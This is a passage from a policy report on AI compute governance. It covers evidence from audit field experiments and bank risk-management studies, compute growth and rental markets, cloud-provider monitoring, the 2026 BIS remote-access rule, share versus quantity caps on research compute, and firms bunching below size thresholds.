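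- The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had chosen at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the reports matched the repeat readings.

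Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, and the engineers' readings showed that 29% of audit reports were false passes. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

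The factories responded too. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution in the treated group was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their emissions most.

False passes also make audit reports less useful for prediction. Suppose 60 of every 100 readings are truly below the limit and auditors report all of those correctly. With 29 false passes, 89 readings pass and a third of those passes are wrong, compared with 9% of 66 passes when there are six false ones. The 60 is invented, but with any similar figure, a regulator who used the old reports to choose factories for inspection would have overlooked many of the worst ones.

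Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. Their evidence that accuracy pay helped in the second year does not come from random assignment. California is considering assigning auditors to AI companies, but assignment is only one of the four parts. Without repeat readings, nobody would have known which auditors were telling the truth. The old system already had standard independence rules, such as rotation and the threat of losing a licence, and they had not prevented false reports.

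### Who receives the information

Finding misconduct may not help if the findings reach only the people responsible for it. Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) used a field experiment to study the effect of telling people about a large natural gas discovery in Mozambique (*Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*). In some communities only local leaders received the information, while in others it also reached citizens, some of whom took part in public discussions. The sample was 2,065 heads of household, according to Benevit (2023) in *What Explains the Low Development in Countries with Natural Resources?*

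When only leaders knew about the expected wealth, they captured more for themselves and tried harder to get a share of it. When citizens also knew and discussed it, they took part more in local affairs and violence fell. Armand and colleagues measured these outcomes with surveys, conflict records, and games and tasks that revealed how people behaved. 3ie (2019) concludes in a brief on the study that information campaigns should aim at citizens as well as leaders.

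This trial tested disclosure rather than audits, since nobody inspected the leaders' accounts. It followed communities that were anticipating a boom, so it cannot show what happens to the gas money itself. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the information rather than the discussions.

Olken found something similar in Indonesia when he tested anonymous comment forms. Missing spending fell by about 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the forms, although not every version of that estimate is statistically significant. It did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The neighbourhood heads appear to have given the forms to people who liked the project, because the comments they collected were more favourable even though more money was missing. A regulator that surveys an AI company's staff about safety would have the same problem if managers chose the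 respondents.

### How well audit findings identify the worst cases

None of these experiments was designed to test prediction, but two contain some evidence about it. In Indonesia, the auditors rated each village's paperwork and construction, and Olken compared the ratings with the engineers' estimates of missing spending. A village whose paperwork score was one standard deviation better had about 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. The construction score had no clear relationship with missing spending.

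This relationship is real but weak. Missing spending had a standard deviation of about 34 points across villages, so a change of one standard deviation in the paperwork score went with a change of only about a sixth of a standard deviation in missing spending. Some of the variation was measurement error by the engineers, which would make the auditors look less accurate than they were, but the score would still have been a poor way to rank individual villages. A pass or fail grade would have been worse, because the auditors found at least one fault in 90% of the villages they visited.

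The auditors also rated the villages after the roads were finished, so at best their scores detected theft that had already happened. The study does not cover whether the same officials would steal from the next project.

Avis and colleagues found that municipalities where auditors reported more corruption were more likely to later face a police operation or see their mayor convicted. They found no such relationship for mismanagement. But the audit office sent its reports to the police and prosecutors, who used them to choose targets and build cases, so a bad report could have led to the legal action it appeared to predict. A regulator of AI developers would have the same problem if it measured risk by its own enforcement actions, because it would investigate companies with bad audits more often.

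### Risk controls at American banks

The closest parallel among companies comes from banking, where researchers measured controls first and losses later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, created a Risk Management Index that scores the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Independence matters because a risk manager who depends on the traders for pay or promotion will find it hard to stop them.

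Ellul and Yerramilli built the index by hand from information on how the 74 largest listed bank holding companies organised their risk management. The index therefore measures risk managers' formal authority, but not whether anyone listened to them, which was the weakness at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

Banks with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities packaged by private firms, a major source of losses in the financial crisis. They had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer loans that borrowers had stopped repaying, and better profits and share returns. Over the longer span from 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one period also had lower tail risk in the next, meaning that they lost less in the worst cases.

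This is evidence that a measure of controls can predict harm. The scores describe the banks before the crisis, and the outcomes are losses, which don't depend on the researchers' judgment. The sample also includes only large companies, and a compute threshold is least able to distinguish between AI developers when they are large.

Banks with strong risk management may also differ in other ways, however. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk manager and avoid mortgage securities, and that caution would explain both the high score and the low losses. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by controlling for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture. But if a new chief executive strengthened risk management and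 sold risky assets in the same year, risk management would still look more effective than it was.

They also accounted for banks that tightened their controls after a loss, and the relationship remained. But the controls were not assigned at random, and cautious banks may have chosen stronger ones. If caution explains much of the relationship, forcing a reckless bank to hire a risk manager might change very little.

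A later study of American banks, *Risk governance*, comes slightly closer to testing controls that a regulator has demanded. It covers banks that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened, and finds that boards' practices for deciding how much risk to accept were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk. The same doubt applies if the more careful boards adopted these practices more fully.

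Holding size constant means that the index added information to size. It does not show that controls predict losses better than size does.

### From roads, factories and banks to AI developers

The studies support the two claims to different degrees:

| Study | Do audits reduce misuse? | Do audit results or controls predict harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, Indonesia | Yes, by about eight percentage points | Weakly, and only for theft that had already happened |
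| Avis and colleagues, Brazil | Yes, by about 8% | Possibly, but audits also prompted the legal action |
| Duflo and colleagues, India | Yes, when auditors had reasons to tell the truth | Not tested, though more accurate reports should help |
| Armand and colleagues, Mozambique | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ellul and Yerramilli, United States | Not tested | Yes, among large banks |

The evidence that audits deter is much stronger than the evidence that they predict, because it comes from random assignment in three countries. But it may be harder to apply to AI developers. Stealing from a road budget is deliberate, and people do it less when they expect to get caught. The failures at OpenAI in July were mostly weak isolation and poor judgement about alerts, which are closer to what the Brazilian auditors called mismanagement. The threat of an audit should discourage a company from misreporting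 its compute or secretly breaking a limit on research, but it may do less about a risk the company hasn't noticed.

Most of these studies also had physical or financial evidence to check claims against, such as holes in a road, repeat pollution readings or a bank's losses. An auditor can check a developer's chip total in this way, but not the purpose of a training run. A second auditor could reclassify a random fifth of the jobs, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings, but this would show only whether the two auditors agree. Drills in which the auditor secretly plants rule-breaking jobs are closer to a physical measurement, because the auditor knows in advance that those jobs break the rules.

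The Indonesian villages reported prices almost exactly and inflated the quantities of material, probably because anyone can check the price of gravel but few people will dig up a road to see how much is there. This suggests that a developer trying to mislead an auditor would report its chips accurately and misreport what it used them for.

The results also depended on the consequences for those audited. Village heads faced elections, Brazilian mayors faced the police, and Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. If an audit of an AI developer leads to no penalty and is not published, it lacks most of what seems to have made these audits work.

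Researchers could repeat the bank study with AI developers by scoring each company's controls now and comparing the scores with later incidents. But there are far fewer frontier developers than the 74 banks in that study. The financial crisis also put every bank under strain at about the same time, and their losses became public whether or not they wanted to disclose them. AI incidents are rarer and easier to conceal. Running the same drill at every developer would help because the results would be comparable.

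An index may also work less well once companies know that their score has consequences. Ellul and Yerramilli scored the banks' 2006 risk management retrospectively, so no bank had designed it to score well. If a high score meant lighter regulation, companies could appoint risk managers with impressive titles and little power. The readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat show how companies and their auditors may respond when a number determines the penalty.

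There are so few developers that a regulator could not learn much by auditing some companies and leaving others alone. Instead, it could choose at random which teams or which weeks of job logs to examine closely within each company. If teams that expected a close check left fewer jobs without an owner or fewer alerts without a response, that would be direct evidence of deterrence. However, teams in the same company talk to each other, so the comparison teams might improve as well.

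## What changes when developers can buy more compute

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute endowment doubled about every five months during 2025. At that rate, an auditor who counts a developer's chips in January could find several times as many in December. A developer can add compute by renting chips by the hour, signing a contract for future capacity or building a data centre. How long each takes determines how long a measurement of its endowment stays useful.

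### Three ways to get more chips

Renting by the hour is the fastest way to get more compute because the chips are already running in someone else's data centre. In mid-October 2026 the price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs $19 million at the lower price. That is nearly three times what Heim and Koessler's assumptions imply, so fewer small firms can afford to cross the threshold than it first seemed. But a startup with $19 million could do so without owning a chip. The run would take about a month on 10,000 chips, or nine and a half months on 1,000.

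GPU rental prices rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle, but estimates of the increase differ. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports prices from the data company Silicon Data that show the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, and the newer B200 rising by only about 15%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm a16z that show increases of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. The firm has invested in Volta, a cloud startup that benefits from high rental prices. Some of the difference may come from mixing hourly rentals with longer ones.

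Large developers need so many chips that they sign contracts that run for years. Anthropic agreed to pay Volta $10 billion over six years for capacity at an existing site in Norway, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* (2026). In the same month, it reportedly agreed to pay Nscale, another cloud company, $45 billion over six years for capacity at the Monarch campus in West Virginia (ITPro, *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*, 2026).

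| Route | Example | Time until the chips are available |
|---|---|---|
| Rent by the hour | Spare chips at a cloud company | Hours or days, if any are free |
| Contract at an existing site | Anthropic and Volta, 133 megawatts | About 7 months for the full amount |
| Contract at a new site | Anthropic and Nscale, 460 megawatts | About 16 months |
| Build | The Monarch campus | Nearly two years from the public announcement to the first phase |

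Some large purchases are faster. A deal that SpaceX and Anthropic disclosed in May gives Anthropic the use of two SpaceX data centres for about $1.25 billion a month, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. At that rate, the contract accounts for more than a third of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. A developer can apparently add a large part of its compute within months if another company already has the chips and is willing to let it use them.

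Developers can also pay to get electricity sooner. In November, Anthropic took over another company's orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). The generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, paid once. The Nscale contract costs roughly $16 billion per gigawatt every year, so a developer that can afford the compute can easily afford the generators.

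A small developer has a shorter wait for chips, since a thousand spare chips are easier to find than a hundred thousand, but it pays more for each one. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* notes that large companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while startups and small cloud companies have less bargaining power. Anthropic and Microsoft have together reserved 1.8 gigawatts at the Monarch campus, where the first stage of the power plant will generate at most 2 gigawatts.

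### Counting contracts as well as chips

If a developer's compute endowment grows as fast as Anthropic's did in 2025, then just before each annual count the developer has nearly six times the compute recorded in the previous one. A model's training compute doesn't have this problem, because it changes only if the developer trains the model further.

A regulator could keep its figures more current by also asking for signed contracts and delivery dates. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how much of a developer's growth a regulator could see in advance. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts the contracted capacity at 14.8 gigawatts, to be delivered over the coming years.

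Some of the contracted 14.8 gigawatts may be delivered late or never, though. Volta was only a few months old when Anthropic signed with it, and Nscale had one data centre of its own in operation. Nvidia invests in Volta and also supplies its chips, and critics cited by The Decoder warn that such ties could magnify losses if demand for AI is weaker than expected.

### Successful developers buy more compute

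Developers buy chips partly because their existing models sell well. When Anthropic ordered several gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom in April, it cited surging demand. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* (2026).

Compute is therefore endogenous. A capable model brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips, which help to train the next model. An invented example shows what this does to the statistics. Suppose that one more unit of compute raises a developer's capability by 0.2 units, and one more unit of capability raises its compute by b units:

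capability = 0.2 × compute + other causes

compute = b × capability + other causes

The other causes, such as research talent and rich backers, are independent of each other and vary equally.

| | True effect of one unit of compute | Average capability gap between developers one unit of compute apart | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success buys no compute (b = 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Success buys compute (b = 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

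The feedback makes size a much better filter, because developers with capable models end up with a lot of chips. But it also makes the effect of compute on capability look three times as large as it is. Taking away one unit of compute would lower capability by 0.2 at first, rather than the 0.6 a regulator might expect, and by only slightly more once the loss of revenue had also reduced the developer's compute purchases.

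Chips that a developer orders after a successful model may arrive a year or more later, so its current compute partly reflects earlier successes. Compute will therefore understate the capability of a company that has just made a breakthrough. Laboratories without sales can also buy compute with investors' money, so success is only one reason a developer may have a lot of it.

### Is compute like oil?

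The feedback weakens the comparison between compute and oil. Much of the resource-curse argument concerns rulers who receive income without having to build anything, whereas a developer has to persuade customers or investors to pay for its chips.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that compute, like oil, is scarce, valuable, concentrated and controllable. By its figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. This is a good case for states to treat compute as a strategic resource. It has little bearing on whether having a lot of compute makes a developer careless, since the essay treats more compute as an advantage for whoever owns it.

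Even when a company earns its money, the money can arrive faster than the company can expand its controls. The Information reports that demand for Anthropic's products took the company by surprise. By August its annualised revenue was about $47 billion, more than five times the figure at the end of 2025. Controls can become weaker relative to the task even if nobody cuts them. If a developer's chips increase sixfold in a year while the staff who respond to alerts only double, each staff member has three times as many chips to watch.

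There is little evidence for this. Anthropic has admitted that growth put "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure, but it meant slow and unreliable service for customers. OpenAI's compute endowment more than quadrupled in the year before its staff mishandled the alerts that preceded the Hugging Face attack. That fits the argument, but it is one case, and OpenAI has not published how many people it had handling alerts. The argument is also weaker when chips take a long time to arrive, because a contract that delivers them in 16 months leaves time to hire and train people. The danger is therefore greatest when a developer rents chips that are already running.

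### Rented chips and the customers who use them

A register of AI chip owners would list almost nothing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly all their capacity. Cloud companies have records of that rented capacity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates these records as the easiest monitoring method to use now, because the companies already collect chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

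Each cloud company sees only what its customers do on its own machines. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. If every cloud company warned the authorities once a customer had used half that amount, a developer that divided the work equally among three companies would not trigger a warning. It is technically difficult to split a single training run between providers but easy to split a research programme. Anthropic already uses Amazon, Google and SpaceX for ordinary commercial reasons. To find a developer's total use, a regulator would have to match customers across providers, which requires each provider to know who its customers really are.

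The revoked 2023 executive order had included identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The newest American rule has a narrower aim. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies rented the most advanced American chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore because they could not legally buy them. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service.

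BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026, and expected it to take effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes.
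- The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. American companies are exempt if the government receives monthly reports of the chips' type, number and users.

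Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The figure for an H100 is about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed used earlier, a cluster of that size would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the EU threshold does.

A regulator would still learn little from it about the largest American developers. Suppliers have to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but they don't have to report how much compute an American company rents in the United States. The monthly reports come closest to a record of how much compute developers have, but they cover only five countries.

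The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service, and that BIS had earlier supported a bill to grant that authority. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January, but Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that it would also need the Senate's approval.

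### Capping a share or a quantity

A developer that may use only a certain share of its compute for some purpose can use more by buying more compute. Suppose a rule allows developers to use at most 20% of their compute for capabilities research. A developer with one million chips may use 200,000 for this research. If it buys another million, it may use 400,000. A fixed cap of 200,000 chips would prevent this increase.

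| | One million chips | Two million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed under a 20% share cap | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Allowed under a cap of 200,000 chips | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of compute that the quantity cap allows | 20% | 10% |

The share cap still slows the developer down. Without it, the developer would have 1.32 million chips on research after the purchase, assuming it used 66% of its chips for research, as in Dean and Larsen's example with no slowdown. But the cap doesn't hold research at a fixed level. If the developer's compute grew as fast as Anthropic's did in 2025, the cap would allow more than one million research chips within a year, which is more than the developer owned in total when the rule began. Keeping research at 200,000 chips would then require lowering the cap to about 3.5%.

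Under a share cap, a developer has to add five chips to gain one for research. At October's rental price, that raises the hourly cost of an extra research chip from $2.74 to $13.70. A company with enough customers can recover much of the difference because the other four chips earn money, but a laboratory without sales has to pay for all five. The cap therefore puts the least pressure on developers with the most customers. If idle chips count towards the total, a developer could raise its allowance by keeping cheap old chips it doesn't use, so the rule should count only chips in use.

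A quantity cap avoids these problems, but it needs an accurate conversion between old and new chips, since 200,000 of next year's chips may do far more work than the same number of today's. It also becomes harder to enforce as the developer grows. An audit error of six percentage points is 60,000 chips for a developer with one million and 120,000 for one with two million. The larger developer might report 200,000 research chips when it is using 320,000.

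Neither cap adjusts for better algorithms. A regulator could lower a quantity cap each year to compensate, or raise it by a set percentage if it wanted research to speed up slowly. Either way, the regulator would choose the pace of research, whereas under a share cap the pace depends on how many chips each company buys. California's proposal to cap automated AI research uses a share cap, so the state would have to revise the figure often to hold that research steady.

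### Staying just below the line

Companies can also respond to a size threshold by staying small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the government detailed monthly reports on their staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007.

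In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but France has a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above it. About 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47. Garicano and colleagues inferred from the distribution of firm sizes that the cost of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm hiring its fiftieth worker, the total cost was only about a fifth of one worker's wages, so a modest burden was enough to change how firms behaved.

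The firms just below the 50-employee line were also more productive than the general trend would predict, and some of them would have grown if the law had made growth less expensive. A regulator that looked only at firms above the line would miss some of the most capable ones below it. The bunching may be unusually clear in France, however. Studies of thresholds in several other countries found that firms grew more slowly just below the line but bunched there much less visibly.

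An AI developer whose planned training run would only slightly exceed a compute threshold could shrink the run to avoid it without making the model much weaker. Under the scaling law described earlier, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ FLOP would raise the avoidable loss by less than 2%. Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion produces a weaker model holds for deep cuts but hardly matters for a 10% cut. In California, the developer would gain only if it had no other model above the threshold. In the EU, most of the heavier duties apply to each model separately, so even a large developer could benefit.

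It is not established whether developers keep models just below a threshold to avoid it. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year, while only a few dozen AI models exceed even the lower threshold, and their developers seldom publish exact totals. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not clear evidence of bunching, because the company also said that many took far less, and developers avoiding the threshold would have stopped just short of it.

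### Shortages that money cannot quickly relieve

In late 2026, developers often can't get more chips when they want them, although everything above assumes they can. The research firm TrendForce expects memory chips, which every AI processor needs, to remain in short supply through 2027, according to The New Indian Express. One Nvidia workstation chip that sold for about $8,565 in March 2025 later reached $16,000. Because so much production depends on TSMC, other companies cannot quickly make up a shortfall in the most advanced chips. Anthropic may have moved ahead in the queue for generators by taking over another buyer's order, but that did not increase the total supply.

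When supply is fixed in the short run, a developer that adds chips quickly has to get chips that others would have used, so large gaps between developers tend to last. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to catch up within a year if the leaders have already reserved most of the next year's output. Counting chips and contracts should identify the leading group for about a year, even though each company's total keeps changing. The order within that group is less stable, because a single deal like the one with SpaceX can quickly move a company up.

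Export controls also make endowments harder to increase, especially for Chinese developers, and they may become stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a bipartisan push to add tighter chip controls to the year-end defence bill. Export controls can also shrink an endowment suddenly. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) explains that the new BIS rule gives foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit 90 days to obtain a licence. A Chinese developer that rents most of its compute abroad could lose much of it by the end of February 2027.
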